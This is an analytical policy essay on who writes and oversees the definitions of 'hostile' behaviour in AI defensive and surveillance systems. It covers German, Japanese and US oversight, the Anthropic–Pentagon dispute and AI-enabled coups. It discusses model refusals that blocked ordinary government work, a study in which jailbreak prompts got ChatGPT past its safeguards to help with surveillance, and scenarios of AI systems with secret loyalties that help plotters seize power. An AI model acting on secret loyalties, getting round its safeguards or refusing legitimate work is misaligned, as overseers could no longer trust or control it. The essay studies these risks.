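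The 2020 judgment allowed surveillance without specific suspicion partly because the BND had, in principle, no power to act on what it found. That limit is now changing. The Bundestag passed a broad intelligence reform on November 13, 2026 (Hausding, *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*, 2026). The government's bill would let the BND respond to a "specific threat situation" with active measures, including hacking back and tampering with components (Henrich, *Geheimdienstreform*). The bill restricts such measures to objects. The government says the powers answer a growing threat from foreign intelligence services, and the council will check the legality of certain measures beforehand (Deutschlandfunk, *BND soll künftig auch Sabotage im Ausland betreiben dürfen*, 2026).

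The same search term that once produced a report for the government could now help select a server for sabotage, so a wrong term would do much more damage. If the BND uses such terms to choose targets for active measures, the court would have to decide whether its earlier reasoning still holds.

The bill would also have the council take over from a separate parliamentary commission that approves wiretaps, oversee the domestic intelligence agency as well as the BND, and assume the data protection commissioner's role in overseeing the agencies. Its membership would rise only from six to eight. One body could then follow a case from beginning to end, which the government calls more efficient. Reporter ohne Grenzen, the German branch of Reporters Without Borders, said in July 2026 that the council was structurally too weak for the job and that the bill dropped existing safeguards, including a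 ban on certain search terms.

### Japan's commission on attacking servers

Japan passed an active cyber defense law in May 2025. It lets the police, and in the most serious cases the military, break into and disable a server that attackers are using, even one in another country. Disabling a server is closer to Vermeer's proposed hunter-killer AI than searching intercepted emails is, although officials rather than software must choose the target.

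The statute partly defines the trigger. Officials must find that attackers are using the server and that serious harm to life, health or property could follow if nobody acts. They must then ask an independent commission to approve the operation. The prime minister appoints its chair and four other members with the consent of both houses of parliament and can't dismiss them at will. If waiting would be too dangerous, officials can act first and notify the commission afterward.

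The commission approves operations one by one, so it can check each proposed target against the statutory conditions. This matters because the owner of a "hostile" server may be another victim. Attackers often hide behind servers they have hijacked from hospitals, schools or small businesses. The commission is less able to stop the government from persuading parliament to loosen the conditions.

Japan is introducing the law in stages and plans to have the full system running in 2027. The commission therefore has almost no record to show whether it will refuse a request that the government badly wants approved.

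| | US rules of engagement | German search terms | Japanese action against servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the definition | The Joint Staff, then commanders for each mission | The BND or a foreign partner, within limits set by law | Parliament sets the conditions, and officials identify the server |
| Who must approve it | The secretary of defense approves the standing rules, but the authority to declare a force hostile is secret | The Independent Control Council | The commission, except in urgent cases |
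| Who sees individual uses | Commanders and military lawyers | The council | The commission |
| Who can remove the overseer | The secretary of defense can fire military lawyers | Parliament's oversight panel elects members, and the government can't dismiss them at will | The prime minister appoints members with parliament's consent but can't dismiss them at will |

The American arrangement is the quickest and can respond to threats nobody anticipated, but it offers the least protection against a secretary who wants the definition to cover the wrong people. Germany and Japan have someone outside the operator review a proposed target before the operator acts. None of the three countries requires the overseer to approve both every change to the definition's wording and every use of it, so a government may still be able to broaden whichever one the overseer isn't checking.

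### NSPM-7 and domestic terrorism

On September 25, 2025, President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7) on domestic terrorism and political violence. It describes what police, prosecutors, tax officials and banks should look for. The memorandum doesn't mention AI, but any of these groups could put that description into an automated system.

The White House's *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025) begins by citing the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, two attempts on Trump's life, the killing of a healthcare executive, an attempt to kill Supreme Court Justice Brett Kavanaugh, and a shooting at an immigration facility in Dallas the day before the document was issued. It also cites an increase of more than 1,000% in attacks on immigration officers, without giving the numbers being compared. The administration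 argues that organized networks recruit, fund and encourage the attackers, so the police should investigate the networks before more people die.

The memorandum then lists what it claims are common motives for the violence, including anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity, "extremism on migration, race, and gender" and hostility toward people with traditional views on family, religion and morality. Most of these are opinions that Americans can lawfully hold. A defender could reply that the memorandum describes the motives of violent people, as a police report might mention a murderer's politics, without making those motives a crime.

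That reply is weaker for a later instruction, in which the memorandum directs the attorney general to identify behaviors, "recurrent motivations" and other signs common to the organizations that coordinate such acts, so that officials can prevent potential violence. This can make a shared opinion a reason to look at someone who hasn't been violent. Suppose that 20 million people hold one of the listed opinions and 200 of them are planning an attack. A system that flagged people for that opinion alone would be right about one person in 100,000.

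The memorandum also uses two different descriptions of terrorism. It relies on the definition in federal law for recommending that a group be called a "domestic terrorist organization". That definition requires criminal acts that are dangerous to human life and appear intended to intimidate the public or influence the government. The memorandum's list of "politically motivated terrorist acts", which is used for setting priorities, includes trespass, organized doxing (publishing someone's private details) and civil disorder. Doxing can put lives at risk, but a sit-in can be trespass without endangering anybody, so the second description does not require danger to human life.

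It also covers people who give money. Terrorism task forces led by the FBI must investigate funders and the employees of organizations that aid the criminal conduct, and the tax authority must ensure that no tax-exempt group finances political violence, even indirectly. The Treasury must advise banks on filing suspicious activity reports. Through that advice, the government could influence what triggers an alert in banks' monitoring software without operating the software or ordering a particular change. A bank that fears a penalty for missing suspicious activity has a reason to read the advice broadly.

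Critics object that the real targets are opponents of the president. The ACLU of Maine's *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025) says the memorandum in effect adds nonprofits and activists to Trump's list of the "enemy within". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads it more narrowly, saying it creates no new legal authority but signals aggressive use of existing laws. Both readings can be right, because an organization can be harmed without new legal powers. No federal law lets the president ban a domestic group as Britain banned Palestine Action, and prosecutors must still prove an ordinary crime. But an investigation, a report from a bank or a tax inquiry can damage an organization long before a judge considers the evidence.

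On December 4, 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi sent a memo on carrying out the order to federal prosecutors, law enforcement agencies and the Justice Department's grantmaking offices, according to the Council on Foundations' *Presidential Memorandum*. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Issues Sweeping New Domestic Terrorism Directive* (2025) says the memo directs agencies to reexamine past incidents, including doxing of officers and interference with federal employees, and to identify anyone who organized or paid for them. The law firm warns organizations to expect new questions about closed matters.

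Bondi's memo also ordered the FBI to compile a list of groups "engaged in acts that may constitute domestic terrorism". Trump's memorandum had referred to activities "meeting the definition" of domestic terrorism. The phrase "may constitute" lowers the standard from acts that fit the legal definition to acts that might. Investigators reasonably start with suspicion, but a list based on suspicion becomes dangerous if other agencies treat it as a finding.

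Schumer (2026), the Democratic leader in the Senate, called it an "enemies list" in a letter to the Justice Department. He objected that it was secret, lacked clear standards and could treat groups differently depending on whether they supported the president. Protect Democracy's *Demanding transparency on the administration’s nonprofit “enemies” lists* describes requests for records about any lists of nonprofits and the government's communications with banks. These documents show that the government ordered a list but not who is on it, so they can't show whether officials have applied the definition evenly.

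The president and attorney general wrote the definition used for this list, no outside body had to approve it, and the FBI compiles the entries for the deputy attorney general. Courts can reject a prosecution, but the memorandum states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government. A group that is never charged may have no obvious case to bring, and may not even know it is on the list.

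### The loss of members at the US oversight board

Congress had already created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which might have asked such questions about counterterrorism programs. The board can examine secret programs and report on them, and it had reviewed XKeyscore. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, including Travis LeBlanc, who had criticized the XKeyscore review. Only one of the five seats remained filled. The board needs three members for a quorum, so it couldn't start new reviews or issue reports in its own name.

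LeBlanc and another removed member, Edward Felten, sued. The law describes the board as independent but doesn't specify when the president can fire its members. The administration argued that he could remove them at will because they were executive branch officials. A district judge disagreed in May 2025, but an appeals court let the removals stand while the case continued. The board finished 2025 with one member and no quorum.

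The government did not have to shut down any surveillance program while the board was inactive, because the programs had never needed the board's approval. Even a full board could only have investigated, advised and published what secrecy rules allowed. A president who disliked its questions could remove the members with almost no disruption to operations.

### What AI laws reach

The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company runs them. The Act can still apply when a police force uses the same system for ordinary law enforcement. Governments therefore have an incentive to describe a system's purpose as national security. The uses with the most dangerous capabilities are also the most likely to be exempt.

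Outside that exclusion, the strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including some used in policing, border control and hiring. The marketplace's credential agent probably isn't high-risk. One of the few ways a security product might qualify is as a safety component of critical infrastructure, but under the Act's introductory text, software used solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count as one.

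Editing a system's definition of hostile behavior may not trigger a new assessment, even if the system is high-risk. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A provider who says from the start that customers can rewrite the policy text has arguably planned for those changes. Retraining the model could then attract more scrutiny than changing whom it treats as hostile, although changing the definition may matter more to the people affected.

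The audits that Illinois SB 315 requires would cover a trigger definition only if it falls within their scope. An auditor checking whether an AI developer follows its own safety plan would have no reason to read the marketplace's clause about data collection, because the marketplace is a customer that wrote the clause itself. The audit might cover a monitor that the developer runs on its own agents, if the safety plan depends on it. Even then, the auditor would mainly check whether the monitor catches dangerous behavior, and a definition that catches all of it can also catch critics.

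These gaps leave many decisions to contracts and company policy, as the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon illustrates. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies have been deciding how much risk is acceptable in military systems because governments haven't agreed on limits. They want elected and regulatory bodies to decide instead. That is right in principle, but it doesn't help when an elected government misuses the definition.

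### Overseers under a hostile government

A government that wants to escape oversight can fire the overseer, leave seats empty, appoint loyalists, withhold information or claim that every case is an emergency. Protection against one of these methods often doesn't prevent the others.

The most valuable safeguard is requiring the overseer's approval before an operation can begin. Trump could disable the US oversight board without interrupting any surveillance. If Germany's council or Japan's commission lost its members, the operations that need its approval would become unlawful, apart from urgent ones. A government that wants to continue those operations must therefore keep the body staffed.

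It can still try to fill the body with supporters. taz points out that the German panel elects council members by majority, so they could all be lawyers close to the government. Requiring a two-thirds vote would give the opposition a say, though it would also let the opposition block appointments. Long terms that end at different times slow a takeover. If m members each serve L years and their terms end at even intervals, one seat opens every L/m years. A government that needs k seats for a majority has to wait between

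(k − 1)L/m  and  kL/m

years. For eight members with 12-year terms, a majority of five takes between 6 and 7.5 years, longer than most governments last. For five members with five-year terms, a majority of three takes only two to three years. The calculation assumes that nobody resigns and that the government can't dismiss members or add seats. With a power to dismiss, the wait can shrink to a day.

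An overseer also needs information that the government can't withhold, and a right of access is much weaker when the only remedy is a complaint to the operator's superiors. In 2026 Germany's data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, lost a case seeking information from the BND. According to heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner cannot sue for access to BND information*, the Federal Administrative Court held that she had no right to sue for it and could only object. The Chancellery, which supervises the BND, had already rejected her objection.

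Emergency powers can undermine a strong approval rule. Under Germany's bill, the domestic intelligence agency could begin urgent surveillance before the council approved it, but would have to stop if approval didn't come within four days. That works fairly well for a wiretap, because the agency can stop listening and delete the recordings. As with emergency edits, a time limit does little good when the action can't be undone. Destroying a server should therefore need approval beforehand unless lives are in immediate danger.

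It also helps if people outside the government can start a case. German members of parliament failed to get the NSA's search terms, but journalists later persuaded the Constitutional Court to reject the rules under which the BND used such terms. The BND didn't choose the court's members, and the case could be opened without a parliamentary majority. A second overseer is most useful when it is appointed by someone different and learns about abuse in a different way. Combining several bodies' work in one council, as Germany plans, makes coordination easier but means a hostile government would need to capture fewer people.

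All these protections depend on the operator obeying the law. Engineers can make disobedience harder by building the system to reject any definition without the overseer's digital signature. A government that controls the computers could have this check removed, but only by engineers who knowingly agreed to do it.

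## Whether the AI or its developer should refuse a new definition

Like the engineers who run a defensive system, the company that developed its AI model can refuse to widen the definition of hostile behavior. The company can forbid certain uses in its terms and train the model to decline certain requests. An operator can't remove either limit by rewriting the trigger definition, because neither is part of it.

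### What each limit can detect

Terms of use work only if the developer learns that a customer has broken them. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can look for violations in its customers' traffic, but one that delivers the model to a customer's network usually can't. Anthropic supplies US national security agencies with a version of its Claude model called Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the usage policy for military work as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and can't directly see how the military uses the model. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't intervene.

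A trained refusal works wherever the model runs, without anyone having to read logs. But a policy-conditioned classifier usually receives only the policy and one record at a time. A policy that tells it to flag everyone who criticizes the president gives it a reason to refuse in the wording. With the marketplace's clause about collecting data, however, the model can only confirm, as a human reviewer would, that the rights group's tool broke the rule.

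An observer who can see many cases is in a much better position. Suppose that critics of the operator make up 3% of the agents flagged under an honest rule and 6% under a rule meant to catch them. Before seeing any flags, the observer puts the chance of redirection at 1%. One flagged critic doubles the odds, which raises the estimate to about 2%, far too little to justify a refusal. Now suppose the observer sees 500 flags, and 30 of them fall on critics. If the flags are independent, the odds change by a factor of

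(0.06 / 0.03)³⁰ × (0.94 / 0.97)⁴⁷⁰ ≈ 415

and the estimate rises to about 81%. A developer with access to the traffic could do this calculation if it knew who the critics were. A model that judges each case separately can't, because every verdict starts again from 1%. However, giving the developer that access means letting it read whatever the system monitors, which a hospital or an army may have good reasons to forbid.

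Refusals can also obstruct legitimate work, as Hugging Face's staff found when commercial models wouldn't help them analyze an attack. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals because it used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) mentions other government requests that Claude refused, involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence, all of which are ordinary subjects for a security agency.

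The operator of a defensive system must also decide what happens when the model refuses to judge a case. If the system lets the case through, attackers have a reason to make their records look like those of persecuted journalists. If the system blocks it anyway, the refusal does not help the people it was meant to protect.

An operator can avoid both limits by running an open-weight model, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, on its own machines. The developer won't see the traffic, and the operator can retrain the model to stop refusing. A government usually has the staff to do this, though a small marketplace may not.

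### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should think and behave. It tells Claude to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if the request comes from Anthropic, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether somebody is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. A classifier whose input is one agent's activity on a marketplace has no information about any of this.

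Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models. Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialized models don't fully fit the constitution, so the published text may not accurately describe how Claude Gov behaves.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, whose December 2025 version includes "persecution or mass surveillance" among the harms that OpenAI's models should never facilitate. OpenAI also says in it that it won't allow anyone to use its models to erode participation in civic processes. A model can probably recognize mass surveillance more easily than it can judge legitimacy. But an edit aimed at 50 activists may not count as mass surveillance, and the model couldn't treat it as persecution without knowing why the operator chose them.

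### How often ChatGPT helped with surveillance

Both documents describe what the companies want their models to do. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, Hussain (2026) tested what one product actually did. The exploratory study used 110 requests in seven categories, including the targeting of individuals, surveillance code, and disinformation and censorship. Half stated the task plainly, and the rest used jailbreaks, which frame a request to get around a model's safeguards. Hussain sent the requests through ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026 and reviewed every answer by hand.

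ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60%) and 40 of the 55 jailbreak requests (73%). It sometimes said it was refusing but then supplied detailed instructions or working code, so counting stated refusals would have overstated how well the safeguards worked.

Hussain warns that the rates describe this set of requests, not ChatGPT's behavior in general. The set was meant to bring out a wide range of harmful answers, and the jailbreak half used strategies that had already worked in a pilot. Some requests could also have come from people doing ordinary technical work. The gap between 60% and 73% doesn't measure the effect of jailbreaks, because the two halves covered different scenarios. The study still shows that a person who wanted help with surveillance could often get it from a leading consumer product just by asking.

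Helping to build a repressive system is different from making decisions inside one. Tests of SingGuard, DynaGuard and similar classifiers measured how accurately they applied a policy, so a model that refused to apply one would have scored worse. The results do not show whether these classifiers would refuse a repressive policy. Researchers could find out by giving a classifier pairs of policies in the same format, such as a ban on fraud and a ban on criticizing officials, and recording which it refuses to apply. They should include disguised policies like the marketplace's clause as well as openly political ones.

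### Refusals that serve a government

More refusals don't necessarily mean better protection. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from American, Chinese and open-weight developers on political requests that differed in one respect at a time.

One experiment changed only whether an activity took place in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional country. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when it took place in China. Another experiment varied whether the request would help people organize and whether it favored the government. Whether it would help people organize had the larger effect. The Chinese-developed models refused requests to mobilize people more often even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Training a model only to suppress criticism would not explain this. Earlier research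 found that Chinese censors similarly left up much harsh criticism of the government but removed posts that could bring people together.

Liu and colleagues can't tell whether Chinese regulation caused the pattern, because the models also differ in training data and design. The overall differences between Chinese and American models depended on which models they included, so the experiments that changed one detail while keeping the model the same are stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues also found the gap among open-weight models, which suggests that a restriction can remain in a model after someone downloads it. An operator in another country could use such a model in its defensive system and never learn that it treats organizing in China differently.

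A built-in refusal is therefore another definition. Let R be the set of combinations of policy and case that the model won't act on. If the system takes no action when the model refuses, its targets are

T = { x : D(x) = hostile and (D, x) ∉ R }

The operator writes D, but the developer determines R through training, though not always precisely. A refusal can stop the operator from acting against dissidents only because the developer has some control over whom the system acts against. The developer could use that control to protect dissidents, as Anthropic says it wants to, or to protect its own business. For example, it could train the model not to flag the developer's own agents, which would have been useful to OpenAI when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

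### Anthropic's two restrictions

By the fall of 2025, US defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude for more than a year. Anthropic had an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. When the two sides discussed a wider deployment, the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but insisted that the military not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without human involvement.

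Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run such weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

These restrictions were narrower than someone following the public argument might think. The military's terms already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The department could have redirected a defensive system at a journalist in another country and disabled her computer without obviously breaking either restriction.

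The department held that once it acquires a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later said in a court declaration that Anthropic had expected the department to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. If so, the department's objection was serious, because an officer under attack can't wait for a company's permission. Amodei said publicly that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

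Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which would treat it as a danger to national security and shut it out of defense work. Or he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the department and others that depended on it. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. He formally made the designation on March 3, and the next day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on contract language.

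### Two legal definitions of a supply chain risk

Hegseth relied on two statutes with different definitions of a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts.

| | California case | Washington, D.C. case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
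| Do restrictions imposed in good faith count? | No | Yes |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

In the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March. If the Pentagon had real security concerns, she wrote, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*). In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the court found that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model after delivering it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

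The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the broader statute. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions. It also found that the failed contract talks, not Anthropic's public criticism, had caused the designation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended.

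The D.C. ruling creates a problem for any developer that wants its models to refuse repressive definitions. If a model declined to treat a list of protesters as terrorists, the department could cite the refusal as evidence of a supply chain risk, even if the developer had disclosed before the sale that the model would refuse. The department would still have to meet the statute's other conditions, including finding that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether the same reasoning could cover a logistics company that won't send employees into a war zone without enough protection.

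The majority's concern is still partly reasonable, because a commander who needs software to perform a lawful task has the same problem whether the software fails because of sabotage or its developer's principles. That is a good reason to buy another product, but it doesn't explain why the military needed to treat the supplier as a threat.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Full courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse expects the D.C. Circuit to grant this one because it has reversed rulings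 that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

For now, the department can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defense work, but the D.C. ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On November 20, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. In remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two that Anthropic insisted on keeping, according to Lin's account of the negotiations.

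### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general standard, but said it shared Anthropic's two concerns and had a third, about high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It published parts of the contract and, after criticism, revised the surveillance language a few days later.

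The revised text forbids the department to intentionally use OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The looser clause on weapons prohibits the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Because the department writes its own policy, it could narrow this restriction without asking OpenAI to amend the contract, as with an imported list.

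OpenAI relied more on how it would deliver the system. It said the models would run only in the cloud, with safeguards that OpenAI controls and security-cleared staff involved. If that works as described, OpenAI can observe patterns of use that Anthropic couldn't see with Claude Gov. OpenAI would also have more power to interfere, so it is odd that the department treated Anthropic as the greater risk.

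In a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei reportedly dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was criticizing a competitor that had just won the work his company lost, and outsiders have no record of how the safeguards perform on classified systems. OpenAI's contract may give it more information than Anthropic had, but it gives OpenAI less ground to object to what it learns about autonomous weapons.

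### A framework for government contracts

A former Google DeepMind employee tried to write restrictions that would be harder to get around. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* proposes two standards for AI companies whose customers can detain people, spy on them or use force.

The first standard requires an identifiable person to judge each use of force independently. A system fails this standard if it recommends targets too quickly, or recommends too many, for that person to evaluate them properly, so a 20-second check of a name from Lavender would probably not be enough.

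The second standard addresses trigger definitions more directly. It prohibits using bulk data to produce profiles or risk scores for people whom investigators haven't already identified from facts specific to them. Approval for a whole class of people doesn't meet this requirement, and political expression can't be the only reason for examining someone. A judge must approve the analysis for anyone in the United States and for citizens and permanent residents abroad. The standard would exclude most of what the Xinjiang platform did. Unlike Anthropic's restriction, it also gives foreigners some protection.

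But the framework leaves out much of what a defensive AI system does. It doesn't count a cyber operation as force if the operation only disrupts data or networks and carries no foreseeable risk of physical harm. Cyber contracts normally go ahead without prior review. A government could therefore use a defensive system against a newspaper's servers without breaking the first standard, and could avoid the second if it didn't profile individuals. The framework also doesn't cover private operators such as the marketplace.

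If a customer insists on "all lawful use", the company would ask to see the legal memos explaining why its intended uses are lawful, then decide which uses to support. A government that keeps its reasoning secret, as the Justice Department has done with its memo on the boat strikes, would have to disclose it or find another supplier. For uses covered by either standard, the model would have to run in the company's cloud, where the company could monitor and suspend it.

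A review body would examine contracts but couldn't block them. Its seven senior members would be four from AI research, two from the public sector business and one independent expert. A yearly report to the company's AI employees would give the number of times the chief executive overrode the body's findings. Nobody could change or dissolve the body without giving those employees 30 days' notice and listing its unresolved findings.

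All of this depends on employees caring enough to protest or resign, and on the company being unable to replace them easily. Both may be true of leading AI researchers now. The framework also lets the company retire the standards if Congress passes substantial laws on these uses, which addresses the complaint that companies are making rules that legislators should make.

### Should a company be able to overrule an elected government?

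The case for the government begins with accountability. The America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that officials who answer to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war. It adds that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even without intending sabotage. Voters can't remove Amodei the way they can remove a president. If a few companies could decide which lawful policies the government may carry out with AI, they would have a great deal of power without being elected. A company could also be wrong about the facts, particularly when the evidence is classified.

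Anthropic's defenders can answer that declining to provide a service isn't a veto. Hegseth himself said the department had many other vendors. "Lawful" is also a definition, and the government plays a large part in interpreting it. The executive branch writes its own legal opinions, may keep them secret, and can act on them for years before a court rules. NSPM-7 shows how much a president can do with existing powers and a broad description of terrorism. A company that promises to support every lawful use may in practice be promising to support every use the government's lawyers approve.

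The power a company gains by refusing depends on whether the customer can replace it. Suppose five developers could supply a suitable model and each has an independent 50% chance of refusing an abusive request. The chance that all five refuse is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. This should reassure people who worry about a private veto, but it also means that one company's refusal won't protect many dissidents. A refusal may still delay the government, because replacing a model takes time. The Pentagon kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed. If only one developer could supply a suitable model, the chance of refusal would be 50%, and both the protection and the danger of a private veto would be much greater.

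If the company publishes its restrictions and states them before signing a contract, the government can object, buy another product or ask Congress to change the law. A model that pretended to apply a definition while secretly letting some targets escape would deny the government those choices. Outsiders would also have trouble telling a well-meant hidden refusal from a secret loyalty to the developer. It is better for the model to decline openly and for the operator's staff to receive notice of the refusal.

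On this view, a developer is justified in refusing to supply a system for a few serious abuses it has named in advance, but not in demanding approval over individual operations. Anthropic's two restrictions fit that description, but the real-time exceptions Michael described would not. Congress could settle some of the disagreement by banning particular uses of any supplier's systems. Until it does, the penalty on Anthropic gives the other developers a reason to accept definitions they might otherwise have refused. If each developer's chance of refusing falls from 50% to 20%, the chance that all five refuse drops from about 3% to 0.03%.

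## How control of the definition can concentrate power

A government can replace an AI developer that refuses to help it, but every government so far has needed people. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that capable AI could remove that need. Even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse, strike or warn the public, which makes it hard for a small group to seize a country and rule it alone.

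Suppose that a plot needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If AI systems replace all but five of them, the chance rises to 0.99⁵, or about 95%. Real plotters recruit people they trust and threaten the rest, so a large conspiracy has better odds of staying secret than this, but needing fewer people still improves its odds.

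A coup doesn't need the whole army's support either. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers side with whoever they expect to win because they don't want to fight one another. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that the army already supports them, which soon becomes true if nobody contradicts them. Davidson says a coup could likewise succeed if 10% of a country's military AI systems obeyed the plotters and the other 90% did nothing.

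### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

An AI system has a singular loyalty if it openly obeys one leader or small group. Forethought imagines a military that buys robots to replace soldiers during an international crisis. The robots must follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which takes priority, so they sometimes obey illegal orders. This requires no deception. Davidson told AXRP that a president could simply claim that military AI ought to obey the commander in chief.

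A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. The head of an AI company might tell obedient AI systems to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to later ones, until armies were using compromised systems.

Exclusive access gives a few executives or officials far better AI than everyone else has for planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design. They could use it to outmaneuver their opponents, or to give AI systems secret loyalties that nobody else could detect.

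### Where the trigger definition fits

Someone with edit rights to the trigger definition may be able to make a defensive system serve them without retraining it or giving it a hidden loyalty. This is an inference from the argument of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who don't discuss trigger definitions.

Suppose a government's system protects public networks against "coordinated attempts to disrupt public services", and an official adds "or to encourage others to do so". The definition now covers a union that calls a transport strike. The system still does its stated job, which is to act against whatever meets the definition, so an inspector who looked for disobedience or a secret purpose would find neither.

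Control of the definition is less secure for the official than a system's personal loyalty, which might outlast their time in office. A system that follows the definition will serve whoever edits the definition next, so an official who has abused edit rights has a strong reason to keep a successor from getting them.

Narrowing the definition can also help a plot. If the official exempts "authorized continuity-of-government exercises", the system may ignore the plotters while they take over a ministry's network. Davidson's scenario depends on most military systems doing nothing, and an exemption could cause that inaction even in systems with no loyalty to the plotters.

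Forethought comes closest to addressing this problem in an appendix on ambiguous rules. If an AI system tries to infer what whoever wrote a rule meant, that person gains too much power, because their intentions may not be apparent to other readers. If the system defers to a committee that interprets the rules, the committee could stage a coup. If the system interprets the text for itself, someone may find a loophole. "Hostile" is ambiguous in this way, and a person who can also rewrite the rule has even more power than one whose intentions the system has to guess.

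Making AI more reliable doesn't remove the danger of concentrated power. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, an online essay, argues that a perfectly obedient AI is a better instrument for concentrating power than one that obeys only sometimes. Classifiers that follow written policies more accurately are a small example of this greater obedience.

### Testing the argument

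The argument from edit rights to power needs four premises.

1. The defensive capability is strong enough to affect who holds power.
2. Only a few people can edit the definition in force.
3. An abusive edit lasts long enough to be useful, because nobody notices it or nobody can stop it.
4. The targets can't respond effectively.
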